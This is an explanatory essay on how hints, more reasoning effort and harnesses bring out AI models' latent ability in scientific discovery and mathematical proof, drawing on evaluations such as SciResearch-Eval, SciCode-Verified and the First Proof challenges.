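Under METR's rule, telling a model to check proofs rigorously counts as elicitation. If a model that accepts bad proofs finds the errors when told to do so, it already had the ability to judge them, and the default settings did not bring it out. But Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, reports that language models still miss many errors in proofs and flag some that do not exist. A proof checker gives certainty, but only for mathematics that people can currently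 write in a formal language such as Lean.

Finding an error is also different from deciding whether an idea is worth a year's work. A model can look for a gap in a proof by checking it line by line. Swanson's readers, however closely they read, could not have known whether fish oil worked before the clinical trial. Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, told Castelvecchi that choosing which problems to study is more of a judgement call and that people will go on doing it for a while.

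Jiang and colleagues found a related weakness in models that act as judges. The models' scores matched human ratings less well on responses that people disagreed about, even when the responses were of similar overall quality. The comparison used 31,250 human ratings, with 25 people rating each example. Important new ideas tend to divide experts, so a model trained to predict the consensus might reject them. Ratings of chatbot responses are only a rough guide to how models judge research. Blind trials of model ideas test that more directly.

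### What the published record leaves out

A model may also fail because the text it learned from lacks knowledge that researchers use. Georgescu and Narayanamurti, in *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?*, argue that papers record what worked and almost never record failures or dead ends. Researchers pass on the rest by talking and working together, including which methods are worth trying, how to fix a piece of equipment, and what to ignore. Some of this knowledge is lost when a technician retires.

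Part of the written record is missing too. Georgescu and Narayanamurti estimate that about 35% of the roughly 170 million publications in the Dimensions database are free to read, and that deals between publishers and AI companies bring the share available for training to a little under half. They don't count unauthorised copies, so the true share could be higher. They also suggest training one model only on what worked in a field and another on the failures as well, then giving both the same test. This would measure how much the missing failures matter, which is currently guesswork.

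Missing know-how could well explain why models choose experiments badly, but it cannot explain why they overlook connections like the one Swanson found. He saw from two sets of published articles that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients, and he needed no laboratory skill or knowledge of unpublished failures to do so.

Models have done well in mathematics, which Georgescu and Narayanamurti regard as an apparent exception that fits their case because mathematics is among the best-documented disciplines. That success is weak evidence for their case, because mathematics is also one of the few fields where a program can check an answer. If judgement were the bottleneck, we would expect models to do well in mathematics first for that reason alone. Models' performance in a field with thorough records but slow, expensive tests would distinguish the two explanations.

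Models also don't accumulate experience. Developers normally freeze a model's weights after training, so a failed attempt doesn't change the model. Gwern compares this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories, and knows of nobody with it who produced a major new idea. He thinks this alone might explain the whole puzzle.

A harness can reduce the problem by saving notes on what failed and adding them to later prompts. But notes preserve only what the model wrote down, and they don't change how it approaches the next problem the way practice changes a researcher's approach. Developers choose to freeze the model, and Gwern points out that methods for updating a model as it works have existed for a long time.

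### Is there nothing to draw out?

The explanations so far assume that models have at least some of the ability that discovery needs. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI model-hosting company Hugging Face, doubted this in *The Einstein AI model* (2025). He had been a top student who could predict exam questions, but as a doctoral student he found that he was a mediocre researcher because he could not invent anything that was not in a book. He thinks developers are building models of the same type by training them to answer questions that already have answers, so the models fill in gaps between things people know, which he calls "manifold filling".

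For Wolf, a breakthrough means rejecting something everyone believes, as Copernicus did, or seeing an entirely different use for something already known. His example of the second kind is CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, which Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using to edit genes about 25 years after its discovery. He would count inventing Go as a breakthrough, but not move 37, a surprising play by the program AlphaGo in its match against a Go champion, because the problem was already set by the rules of the game.

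Wolf's argument is about how models are trained, which could change. He wanted developers to reward a model for questioning what it had learned, and he proposed testing it on a discovery too recent to be in its training data, to see whether it asked the right questions.

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, a preprint from November 2026, make the stronger claim that the limit is built into this type of model. They describe what a model has to work with as a Past Information Boundary,

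B_P = (t_p, Ω_train, C_train)

where t_p is the date of its latest training text, Ω_train is the range of examples it learned from, and C_train is the set of statistical relationships it learned. A task lies beyond the Novelty Horizon if it meets any one of three conditions:

- it requires extrapolation outside the convex hull of Ω_train, which is the region containing the training examples and everything that lies between them;
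- it requires causal reasoning that C_train does not encode;
- it requires information from after t_p.

The last condition is uncontroversial, and a model can get around it with a search tool. The convex hull is a poor dividing line for text. If texts are described by a list of yes-or-no features, each possible combination is a corner of a many-dimensional cube, and no corner of a cube lies between the others. Every new combination would then be beyond the horizon, including the ordinary new sentences that models write all the time. The causal condition is flawed because, whenever a model succeeds, one can always reply that its training must have encoded the reasoning.

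To test the idea, Kimuya and colleagues used a short circuit in which diodes limit the voltage. They had a model write scripts that generated readings for the circuit, once from basic details and once from the full experimental procedure, and compared the output with real measurements. The generated data were plainly wrong. The real voltage, current and resistance readings disagreed with Ohm's law by about 0.006 ohms, as expected from separate, noisy measurements, while the generated readings disagreed by only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms. With the full procedure, all the generated voltages were below 0.3 volts, too low for the diodes to matter. Because the data were still wrong when the model had more guidance, they concluded that the limit was structural.

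A discrepancy that small is about the size of a computer's rounding error, which is what a script would produce if it calculated one quantity from the other two. It confirms that the data are fake, which was already known. A physicist who wrote such a script without measuring the circuit would also have to invent the sensor noise. The experiment is a good warning against presenting generated data as measurements, but inventing realistic readings is a different task from making a discovery. Failure with a few prompts on one circuit also cannot show that no prompt would work.

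Results in mathematics are a better test of whether the limit is fixed. In April 2026, Liam Price, who has no formal mathematical training, used ChatGPT to solve Erdős problem #1196, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1966. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. According to Castelvecchi, people who had tried the problem started by translating it into the language of probability. ChatGPT's solution kept the original wording, yet Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, said that it implicitly established a link between whole numbers and probability. Jared Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, compared the solution to a chess opening that people had overlooked because of "human aesthetics and convention". A program has since verified the proof.

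The result is hard to reconcile with the view that models can only repeat or interpolate, unless "interpolate" is defined broadly enough to include most of what mathematicians do. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that a year earlier people had thought there might be a fundamental obstruction. Bubeck has a stake in the answer, but Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who is critical of the hype, called the result "reasonably interesting" and thought that the sceptics were wrong about the technology's potential. Castelvecchi adds that most AI solutions still rework known techniques.

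Wolf's narrower claim still holds. He had predicted that models would soon produce a proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, and he said in advance that it would not count. Erdős supplied the question in this case, just as the rules of Go did for move 37. But Wolf also estimates that paradigm shifts happen only once or twice a year in all of science. Nearly every human scientist would fail to meet that standard, so we can conclude little from a language model's failure to meet it.

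### People miss connections too

Alexander replied to Patel that people rarely make such connections either, and gave the link between "happy" and "perhaps" as an example. He doubted that David Anthony had traced the languages of India and Europe to a common source just by having the facts in memory. He imagined someone brilliant who had thought about the subject for years, then happened to hear a few Indian and European words close together. On this view, discovery comes from good rules of thumb and luck, and knowing more facts than anyone else helps less than Patel supposed.

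The reply is fair to models in one way, because Patel compared them with the few people who made a connection and left out the many who had the same facts and missed it. A fair comparison would give people and models the same facts and time, without telling them what to look for, and count the true connections each group found and the false ones it proposed. Litt makes a similar point about mathematics, where "we don't know what makes a human mathematician good at math", so nobody can say which part models lack.

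However, Alexander's reply does not account for how much more models know. Suppose that a specialist knows 10,000 concepts and a model knows a million (both figures are invented). The specialist then has about 50 million possible pairs of concepts, and the model has about 500 billion, or 10,000 times as many. If the model examined a similar share of its pairs, it should find far more good ones, even if it were no better than the specialist at noticing them. Alexander's point that people seldom notice connections therefore works best combined with Gwern's point that models, because they think only when prompted, seldom search for them.

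### What each explanation predicts

The explanations overlap, but they lead to different expectations about three kinds of help.

| Explanation | Hints | Extra computation | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing starts the search | Naming the two facts to combine is enough | Helps if it goes into trying new pairs, not into thinking longer about the same question | Helps little with the same prompt, much more with a new pair each time |
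| Post-training narrows the output | A general request for several unusual answers works nearly as well as a specific hint | Helps if it goes into varied prompts | Gains level off early, and later for the base model |
| Judgement is the bottleneck | Pointing to the best candidate helps more than suggesting new ones | Helps where models can check answers, less where the choice is a matter of taste | pass@k rises, but the model's own choice improves little |
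| Ingredients are missing | Hints help only if they contain the missing fact, failure or technique | Helps little unless the model can run experiments and learn from them | Helps little, because every attempt lacks the same thing |
| There is no latent ability | Nothing short of the complete idea works | No gain | pass@k stays near zero |
| People rarely do it either | The same hint helps people about as much | Finds more connections, slowly | Rises slowly, as it would with more people trying |

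A hint can serve several of these purposes at once. Asking about fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome gives a model a reason to search, but it also singles out one pair from billions, which takes judgement. A correct answer therefore wouldn't show whether the model had lacked the reason or the judgement. To find out, researchers could hide the right pair among a thousand plausible wrong ones and ask which deserves a clinical trial. A model that reliably picked fish oil would have needed only a reason to search, while one that made a good case for every pair would still need someone to choose.

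## How much does an expert's hint change the result?

To find out how much help a model needs, researchers can keep the model fixed, add information in steps and record the step at which it begins to succeed. For Swanson's discovery, the steps might be:

- only a request for new treatments for Raynaud's syndrome;
- general advice, such as to look at research that specialists in the disease don't read;
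- a direction, such as diet;
- the substance itself.

A model that proposes fish oil after the general advice could have made the discovery with very little help. If it has to be given the word "diet", the person who supplied that word deserves some of the credit, and if it has to be given "fish oil", that person deserves nearly all of it. Comparisons of harnesses work the same way, but they change the software rather than the information.

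### The value of a hint in bits

A simple measure makes it possible to compare hints on different problems:

value of a hint in bits = log₂(guided success rate / unguided success rate)

Both rates are per attempt, and each bit halves the average number of attempts needed. If a hint raises a model's success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, the ratio is 500, so the hint is worth about 9 bits and cuts the average number of attempts needed from 1,000 to two. As with the effect of guidance, the unguided rate should be the best rate the model achieves without help.

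The measure works best when unaided success is rare. A model that already succeeds half the time can't gain more than one bit. If a model never succeeds unaided, the ratio has no finite value, but researchers can still set a lower limit. A model that fails 1,000 times in a row probably has a success rate below 0.3%, in which case a hint that raises the rate to 50% adds at least 7 bits. An average over many problems can also hide a hint's large effect on some of them. If a model already solves half the problems in a set and a hint takes another quarter from impossible to certain, the overall rate rises from 50% to 75%, a gain of only 0.6 bits.

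The bigger limitation is that the number doesn't show whether a hint reminded the model of a method it knew or taught it a new one. Suppose one model knows the right method but tries it only once in 500 attempts, and succeeds in half of those. Another model has never encountered the method and finds the answer by chance once in 1,000 attempts. An expert then explains the method in a paragraph, and both models succeed half the time. The hint counts as 9 bits for each model, even though the first already knew the method.

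Reading a model's failed attempts can help show which part of a hint made the difference. The model may already choose the right method unprompted in a share m of its attempts. If it carries the method out equally well whether or not someone suggested it, naming the method can't be worth more than log₂(1/m) bits. A model that already tries the method in one attempt out of ten can therefore gain at most 3.3 bits from being told the method's name. If the whole hint is worth 9 bits, the rest must come from something else in it, such as an explanation of how to apply the method.

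### A simulator that is wrong on purpose

Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026), of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, wrote the hints in *SciResearch-Eval* to distinguish what an AI system cannot do from what it does not think to do. They based their test on a standard laboratory task, measuring a material's thermal properties by heating a sample.

The model has to estimate three properties of an unknown material: how easily heat flows through it, how much heat it stores, and how fast it loses heat to the air. The material is a plate, heated on the front and cooling to the air at the back. The model starts with temperature readings from one experiment and a simulator of heat moving through a plate. It can design four more experiments, choosing how strongly and how long to heat the plate and where to put the thermometers. It then fits the simulator to the readings and reports each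 property, with a range that should contain the true value with 95% probability.

The simulator may be wrong. In some tasks its calculations are too coarse, and in others it leaves out some real physics: the plate may contain a glued joint, radiate heat from its front, lose heat through its sides, or conduct heat differently as it warms up. The model isn't told which problem it faces, and in about 30% of tasks nothing is wrong, so always assuming a fault would be a mistake. The "real" plate is a more detailed simulation, so Weston and colleagues know the true values exactly.

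They grade each range with an interval score, where lower is better. On a logarithmic scale (base 10), for a range from l to u,

score = (u − l) + 40 × (the distance by which the range misses the true value)

A model does best under this rule by giving its honest 95% range. Here are four possible answers when the true conductivity is 0.70:

| Reported range | Contains the true value? | Score |
|---|---|---|
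| 0.68–0.72 | Yes | 0.025 |
| 0.35–1.40 | Yes | 0.60 |
| 0.80–1.75 | No | 2.66 |
| 1.15–1.25 | No | 8.66 |

On one practice task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reported 0.68–0.72 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported 0.80–1.75. The plate conducted heat better when hot, but the simulator treated its conductivity as constant. Opus ran only experiments that heated the plate strongly, so its fits came out too high. Astra also ran experiments with gentle heating, where the simulator's error hardly mattered. Opus could have corrected its answer by extending a straight line through its two fits back to zero heating, which gives 0.71.

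The main test showed the same pattern. Nine models attempted 93 tasks three times each, and 38 of the tasks had missing physics that no available simulator covered. Coverage is the share of a model's ranges that contain the true value, and it should be about 95% for a model that states its uncertainty accurately. On those 38 tasks, coverage was 94% for Astra, 99% for Claude Fable 5.2 (another Anthropic model), 62% for Opus, 56% and 49% for two smaller models from the same Claude 5.5 generation, and 20–39% for older and open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download). The models with good coverage did not get it by giving wider ranges. Astra's ranges were no wider than Opus's, and its typical error was about 0.2%, compared with about 17% for Opus.

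### Three hints

Weston and colleagues added one of three short hints to the prompts of the three Claude 5.5 models. The first gave general scientific advice, such as checking whether the data can determine each property and whether the leftover errors form a pattern. The second, a call for humility, warned that the fitting tool's ranges assume a correct simulator and told the model to widen them if the simulator looked wrong. The third described Astra's strategy, which is to find conditions in which the simulator is still accurate, such as weaker heating, shorter times or other thermometer positions, and to base the answer only on readings from those conditions.

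General advice helped Opus a little but had no detectable effect on Haiku 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5. The call for humility helped none of them. The strategy hint improved the interval score 2.5-fold for Opus, 1.8-fold for Haiku and 1.6-fold for Sonnet, but coverage rose by only 4, 7 and 0 points, respectively. The models' estimates moved closer to the truth, but their ranges also shrank and often still missed it.

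Weston and colleagues wrote the strategy hint after studying how Astra solved these tasks, so they might have accidentally tailored it to them. To check, they publicly recorded their hypothesis before generating new tasks and running the comparison again. The scores improved 2.2-fold, 1.7-fold and 1.7-fold, and coverage again barely changed. The models clearly followed the advice. Opus ran a gentle experiment in 93% of the new attempts, up from 6% without the hint.

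The hint's effect depended on what was wrong with the simulator. When conductivity changed with temperature, coverage rose from 73% to 98% for Opus and from 81% to 98% for Sonnet. The models could evidently carry out the strategy here and just hadn't thought of it. But Opus's coverage rose only from 77% to 80% for glued joints, and fell from 35% to 32% for heat lost through the sides. Gentle heating isn't enough in those cases. The model has to locate the joint and measure on either side of it, or finish the experiment before heat reaches the edges. The hint mentioned thermometer positions and shorter times, but the models didn't design a working experiment from this advice.

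METR's rule would count all three hints as elicitation, since Weston and colleagues added the same text to every task. But every task involves heating a plate, and the strategy hint, "use weaker heating", is an idea about that problem. This makes it closer to guidance, though the idea came from another model and not from a human expert.

### More reasoning and no hint

Opus followed the hints from Weston and colleagues, but its ranges still missed the true value a third of the time. A second experiment shows that Opus had the ability nonetheless. In that experiment, they removed the hints and changed only the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

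| Claude Opus 5.5 on tasks with missing physics | Coverage | Interval score compared with default |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort, no hint | 62% | |
| Default effort, general advice | 67% | 1.4 times better |
| Default effort, call for humility | 63% | no detectable change |
| Default effort, strategy hint | 66% | 2.5 times better |
| High effort, no hint | 76% | 2.9 times better |
| Very high effort, no hint | 97% | 28 times better |
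| Maximum effort, no hint | 93% | 23 times better |

Opus wrote about 22 times as much text per attempt at maximum effort as it did by default, and about 13 times as much at the very high setting, which gave the same benefit. Coverage was slightly lower at maximum effort, mostly because some attempts ran out of their text allowance before the model submitted an answer. When Weston and colleagues doubled the allowance for those attempts, coverage reached 99%.

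This is strong evidence of latent ability. The model's weights were the same at every setting, nobody told it anything new about heat, and it still had only four extra experiments, so whatever it needed was already in the model or in data it could collect. At maximum effort, Opus ran gentle experiments in only 18% of attempts, so thinking longer did not simply lead it to Astra's strategy. Instead, it correctly named the missing physics in 93% of attempts, up from 35%, and nearly always based its answer on one set of readings that it had reason to trust. The hint had pushed it towards a different solution from the one it found when it had more time.

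Opus's default coverage was 62%, its best unaided coverage was at least 97%, and its guided coverage was 66%. The hint therefore improved on the default by 4 percentage points but left coverage at least 31 points below the best unaided result. The comparison with the best unaided result isn't quite fair, because Weston and colleagues tried the hints only at default effort, and a hint combined with long reasoning might do better than either alone. Still, a hint experiment at default settings can lead researchers to credit an expert with a gain that more computation would have produced, or to conclude that a model lacks an ability it has.

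Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 also improved at maximum effort, to 89% and 90%. Among older and open-weight models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Meta's Muse Glimmer and Google's Gemma 4 showed no detectable improvement at their highest settings. The Sonnet 4.5 and Muse Glimmer results are weak evidence that longer reasoning doesn't help those models, because they wrote only 1.5 and 1.3 times as much text as before. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B provides better evidence. Its default reasoning is about as long as Opus's at maximum effort, yet its coverage was 38%, so it probably lacks the ability that longer reasoning brings out in the models that improved. But nobody gave these models the strategy hint, so we don't know whether it would have helped them.

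### Which part of the work fails?

*SciResearch-Eval* gives the model a problem and a faulty tool. *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses the computer game Minecraft to test at which stage models fail when they must also discover how their materials work. The models had to build circuits that light between 4 and 64 lamps at the press of a button, either all at once or in a timed sequence. In the game's wiring, a signal fades by one unit per block and disappears after 15. A component called a repeater restores the signal, but it works in only one direction and adds a delay. A design that lights four lamps therefore fails for 32, and the model has to find out why.

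Zhou and colleagues divided the work into four parts: noticing what one doesn't know, discovering it by experiment, storing the finding in a usable form, and applying it. They then added help for one part at a time. For the noticing part, they gave keyword hints, such as "Signal-Strength-Decay", that pointed to the missing knowledge. For discovery and storage, they added a "scientist", a second copy of the model with instructions for running controlled experiments and a template for recording the results. These are the success rates for five of the eight models, with the value of the hint worked out in bits:

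| Model | No hint | Keyword hint | Hint and scientist | Value of the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.0% | 52.5% | 64.0% | 1.0 bits |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 1.0 bits |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.0% | 46.0% | 59.0% | 1.1 bits |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 14.0% | 29.0% | 43.0% | 1.1 bits |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.5% | 37.5% | 46.5% | 1.8 bits |

An expert's hint of a few words roughly doubled most models' success. For Gemini, success rose another 5.5 points when the scientist summarised its findings in its own way, and 6 more when it used the best template, which records each finding as a claim with its proof, limits and an example. Zhou and colleagues attribute the remaining 36 points to applying knowledge, a leftover category that includes spatial reasoning, writing code and anything else the help did not address. Even with all the help, no model succeeded at the hardest level.

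Zhou and colleagues conclude that for the strongest models the bottleneck is shifting from solving problems to asking the right questions. The table supports this only in part. The hint added about as much for the small Qwen3-32B (27 points) as for Gemini (26.5), so there is no sign that stronger models need more help with noticing. Stronger models fail less often once they have the hint, so noticing accounts for a larger share of their failures without it.

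The keywords also differed in how much they revealed. "Signal-Strength-Decay" identifies what to investigate, but the model still has to find out how fast the signal fades. "Repeater-Signal-Regeneration" comes close to stating the solution, and "Nested-Hub-Fanout" names the layout to build. Zhou and colleagues warn that a hint may work partly by prompting the model to explore at all. A useful control would be to tell the model that it is missing something and should experiment, without saying what is missing. If that alone doubled the success rate, the models would have needed only a prompt to explore, not an expert's knowledge. The models all came out in 2025 or earlier, so the success rates are out of date, but the method would work equally well on newer ones.

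### Adding the scientific background

SciCode, a set of programming problems taken from scientific research, lets evaluators test models with or without an expert's hint. Each problem consists of several subproblems, and each subproblem comes with a background text in which an expert explains the relevant theory. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory includes this text, and its *About SciCode* explains that doing so gives small models a better chance because they need less general knowledge of scientific concepts.

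Early scores were very low. SciCode's *Leaderboard* shows OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, in first place, solving 7.7% of whole problems. By mid-2026 the best models solved about 60% of subproblems and seemed stuck there, largely because of defects in the test. For *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) had specialists check all 65 test problems and found 192 defects that could make a correct solution fail, affecting 58 of the 64 problems they kept. After they fixed these, twelve recent models solved 84–98% of subproblems and 69–92% of whole problems, with the background included.

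Defects like these matter especially in hint experiments. If the grader rejects every correct answer, a hint can't raise the success rate, and researchers may wrongly conclude that the model couldn't use the hint.

On the corrected problems, leaving out the background lowered scores by 10–22 points for subproblems and more for whole problems, where a single failed subproblem counts as a failure:

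| Model | Whole problems solved without background | With background | Value of the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.6% | 90.6% | 0.5 bits |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57.8% | 78.1% | 0.4 bits |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 51.6% | 87.5% | 0.8 bits |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 78.1% | 0.8 bits |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 40.6% | 68.8% | 0.8 bits |

An expert's explanation of the theory is therefore worth less than one bit, because these models already solve 41–66% of the problems without it.

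Hu and colleagues then looked at what the background had supplied, which the bits measure can't show. They examined 31 subproblems that at least two of three leading models failed without the background and solved with it, and found four recurring causes. In two of these, the background seems to have taught the models something. In a problem about light scattering from layers of electrons, the models had assumed half the correct value for the momentum that the light transfers. In another, about nanoparticles held in place by light, they could not reliably rebuild a derivation with many steps, and all three produced different equations, each with its own mistake.

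With the other two causes, the background seems to have served as a reminder. One problem used an unusual version of an equation, and all three models replaced it with the textbook version. The background only repeated information already in the problem, at the point where the models needed it. In another problem, the models chose the right method but made small bookkeeping errors, such as halving a time step twice, and the background worked as a checklist. In other problems, the same kind of text, written by experts for the same purpose, supplied knowledge the models lacked.

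A model's claim that it would have thought of a method without the hint is poor evidence that it would have. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested similar claims from 20 models on six sets of problems, including a modified SciCode. They asked each model whether it could solve a problem without the optional context or, after it had succeeded with the context, whether it could have succeeded without it. The answers reflected a general sense of which problems are hard for language models, but revealed almost nothing about what the particular model could do. On SciCode, they asked Llama 3.1 70B the same question 20 times per problem and used its answers to predict its own success. The average answer from all the models predicted its success better. Researchers therefore have to run a model without the hint to find out whether it needed one.

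### When information makes things worse

A hint can also make a model do worse. *SWE-bench Science* (2026) tests models on repairing scientific software, and the evaluators ran 91 of its tasks both with and without the scientific information. Adding the information raised the number of tasks DeepSeek V4 Flash solved from 15 to 21, but lowered the number for the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol from 33 to 29. In some cases, GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have relied too early on the explanation it was given and stopped checking it against the code.

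The differences are too small to draw much from. GPT-5.6 Sol solved eight tasks only with the information and twelve only without it, a split that chance alone would often produce. Chance would also produce DeepSeek's split of nine and three, though less often. But the possibility of anchoring is a reason to check which problems a model loses with a hint as well as which it gains, because an overall change of zero may hide both.

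### Hints from people who know the answer

Nearly all these hints came from someone who already knew what worked, which makes them stronger than they look. Even a vague-sounding hint like "try diet" for Raynaud's syndrome narrows the search, because someone who hadn't read about fish oil would have had little reason to choose diet over genetics, surgery or many other directions.

Some researchers don't allow hints to state the answer. In *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), a model writes each hint after seeing the correct answer and a wrong one from another attempt, and is instructed not to reveal the correct option or number. But a hint that responds to a mistake still shows the model that it made one, which gives away the answer to a yes-or-no question.

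*Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026), which deals with questions about images, describes a direct test for whether a hint leaks the answer. A separate program gets the hint and the four answer options, but neither the image nor the question. If it picks the right option more often than a program that gets only the options, the hint must have given something away. In this case, the program with the hint did no better. Researchers could test hints for research problems the same way, by giving another model the hint without the problem and having it guess the result. However, the test would not detect a hint that gives away the method, which is often the discovery itself in research.

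Showing that the content of a hint caused an improvement also requires controls, because scores vary from run to run. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) consists of puzzles that people posted online, some with hints from the person who set them. On the 40 puzzles with hints, removing the hints lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's score by 10.5 points and Claude Opus 5.5's by 15. To measure the variation between runs, the evaluators also reran 215 puzzles that had no hints. Overall accuracy on those moved by no more than 1.4 points, so the effect of the hints is probably real. But between 9 and 13 of these puzzles went from wrong to right, and a similar number went the other way. So when a model solves a single puzzle only after a hint, as in most stories about AI and experts, that is weak evidence that the hint made the difference.

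Any extra text might also help by making the model more careful. The other two hints in *SciResearch-Eval* are a good check on this because both had much less effect than the strategy hint, even though the call for humility was about as long and the general advice was about twice as long. A stricter control would recommend a plausible strategy that doesn't work.

None of these controls removes the advantage of hindsight. Researchers could remove it by asking experts who don't know the solution to write the hints, and counting every hint, including the wrong ones. (Replaying a discovery without its human input is a related test.) In the invented example, a hint raises a model's success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, a gain of about 9 bits. If only one expert in eight would have recommended that method in advance, and the wrong recommendations lead nowhere, advice from a randomly chosen expert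 raises the success rate to about 1 in 16. That is a gain of about 6 bits, so the other 3 came from knowing the answer.

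## How much more do better tooling and more computation get from the same model?

Unlike a hint, which gives a model information about a problem, a harness should add only tools, extra attempts and checking. Comparing the same model with and without a harness therefore measures part of the elicitation gap. The best comparisons of this kind in research come from First Proof. After its February 2026 challenge, it ran two more batches of ten solved but unpublished problems, under much tighter controls.

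### February: an open contest

The organisers posted the first ten problems on 5 February and gave anyone a week to solve them. When they tried public models themselves, the models wrote confident proofs for all ten problems, but only those for problems 9 and 10 were correct, according to *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (Howlett, 2026). A nearly identical proof of problem 9 already existed. An archived copy of one organiser's website also contained a sketch of a proof for problem 1, but the models still couldn't fill in the gaps.

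Many amateurs and researchers entered with their own prompts and harnesses. Howlett's early impression was that they did little better than the public models, and that some of their entries came from week-long dialogues between people and chatbots. All the AI systems together solved at least six of the ten problems, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*. The rise from two to six could have come from better software, unreleased models, help from mathematicians, or the number of entries, so it doesn't show how much the amateurs' harnesses added.

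The largest claim came from OpenAI, which used an unreleased model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, initially thought that six of its ten proofs were probably correct. A week later, *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) reduced this to at least five and withdrew the proof of problem 2. First Proof's rules forbid human mathematical input, but OpenAI staff sometimes told the model to retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. They also asked it to clarify parts of proofs after experts commented, and for some problems they picked the best of several attempts. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, asked Howlett, "how do we judge how much is human and how much is AI?"

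These kinds of help give the model different amounts of information. A request for a clearer proof may change only the wording, though it can also reveal a gap in the proof. Telling the model which strategy to retry gives it more information. If a model has tried eight strategies and a person names the one that works, that person has contributed 3 bits of information, even though the model thought of the strategy. OpenAI published prompts that imitate its staff's interventions, but outsiders would need the full record to measure the effect of those interventions.

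The model also changed during the week. James Lee, an OpenAI researcher, said it was still in training and that it solved problems 9 and 10 at first, then at least three more as training continued. So part of OpenAI's improvement came from a better model rather than better use of the same one.

### June: one model, with and without a harness

For the second batch, the organisers ran every system themselves (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Each system received the ten problem statements and had 24 hours to answer, with no further human contact. Thirty mathematicians refereed the solutions without knowing which system had written them. The editors, who did know, used the referees' reports to rate each solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. An error was minor if the referee would trust a specialist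 to fix it and wouldn't need to check the correction. The top two grades counted as a pass.

| System | Main model | Passed, of 10 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT alone | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

Press reports differed slightly from the official grades. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gave the best system "six or seven". The official grades give ProofCouncil six, but errors on OpenAI's servers left it with no answer to problem 6. ChatGPT on its own solved that problem, and the organisers thought ProofCouncil plausibly would have too. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, ranked UCLA's harness above ChatGPT on its own, but the two passed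 the same five problems, and UCLA's harness cost 41 times as much. Timeouts corrupted Momus's runs, so its score is weak evidence about harnesses.

ProofCouncil used a council of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to check or improve ChatGPT's answers. It solved two problems that ChatGPT alone did not. One of them, Problem 5, was to determine whether a certain random process can settle into more than one long-run pattern. ChatGPT alone skipped the hardest step because it treated a theorem that holds only almost everywhere as if it held everywhere. ProofCouncil took a different approach from the human proof and produced a correct proof that all three referees rated essentially flawless. The same model, GPT-5.5 Pro, did most of ProofCouncil's work, so it seems the model already had the ability to solve these problems, though Claude and Gemini may have contributed.

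The other was problem 3, about how likely a weighted sum of random zeros and ones is to reach its average. The mathematicians who set it thought the most important step was noticing a link to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, an almost 40-year-old statement about sums of numbers. Published work on that conjecture settles part of the problem. ProofCouncil derived a condition that is essentially a case of the conjecture but didn't identify the link, and neither did ChatGPT alone or UCLA's harness. ProofCouncil passed because it proved other cases, some of them apparently new.

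This is close to Swanson's situation, but in a controlled test. One half of the link was available in published results, and ProofCouncil had reached the other half by itself. It still didn't put them together, despite spending $712 on the problem, compared with $16 for ChatGPT alone.

No system solved problems 4, 8 or 10. The ETH team looked into why, and one member, Johannes Schmitt, told Castelvecchi that the systems were sometimes "missing one more critical and unexpected idea" and sometimes had the right approach but could not work out all the details. The referees' comments on problem 4 fit the first explanation. ProofCouncil's answer contained some of the author's ideas but not the most novel one, although it was the harness's most expensive attempt, at $951. Williams thought the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature.

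Researchers could test Schmitt's diagnosis by giving ProofCouncil the missing idea for problem 4. If it then solved the problem, that idea was the bottleneck. If it still failed, it also had trouble carrying out the proof.

### October: nine out of ten

The third batch allowed longer proofs, of up to 12 pages, and penalised wrong answers so that systems had a reason to leave a problem blank. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven problems for $36, while ProofCouncil solved nine for $1,888. Neither had human input during the test.

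ProofCouncil's lead is weaker evidence than it seems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the referees' scores for each problem. ProofCouncil solved three problems that Astra alone missed, but missed one that Astra solved. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven across four disagreements would occur more than half the time. The June results point the same way, which makes a real advantage more likely, but its size is uncertain.

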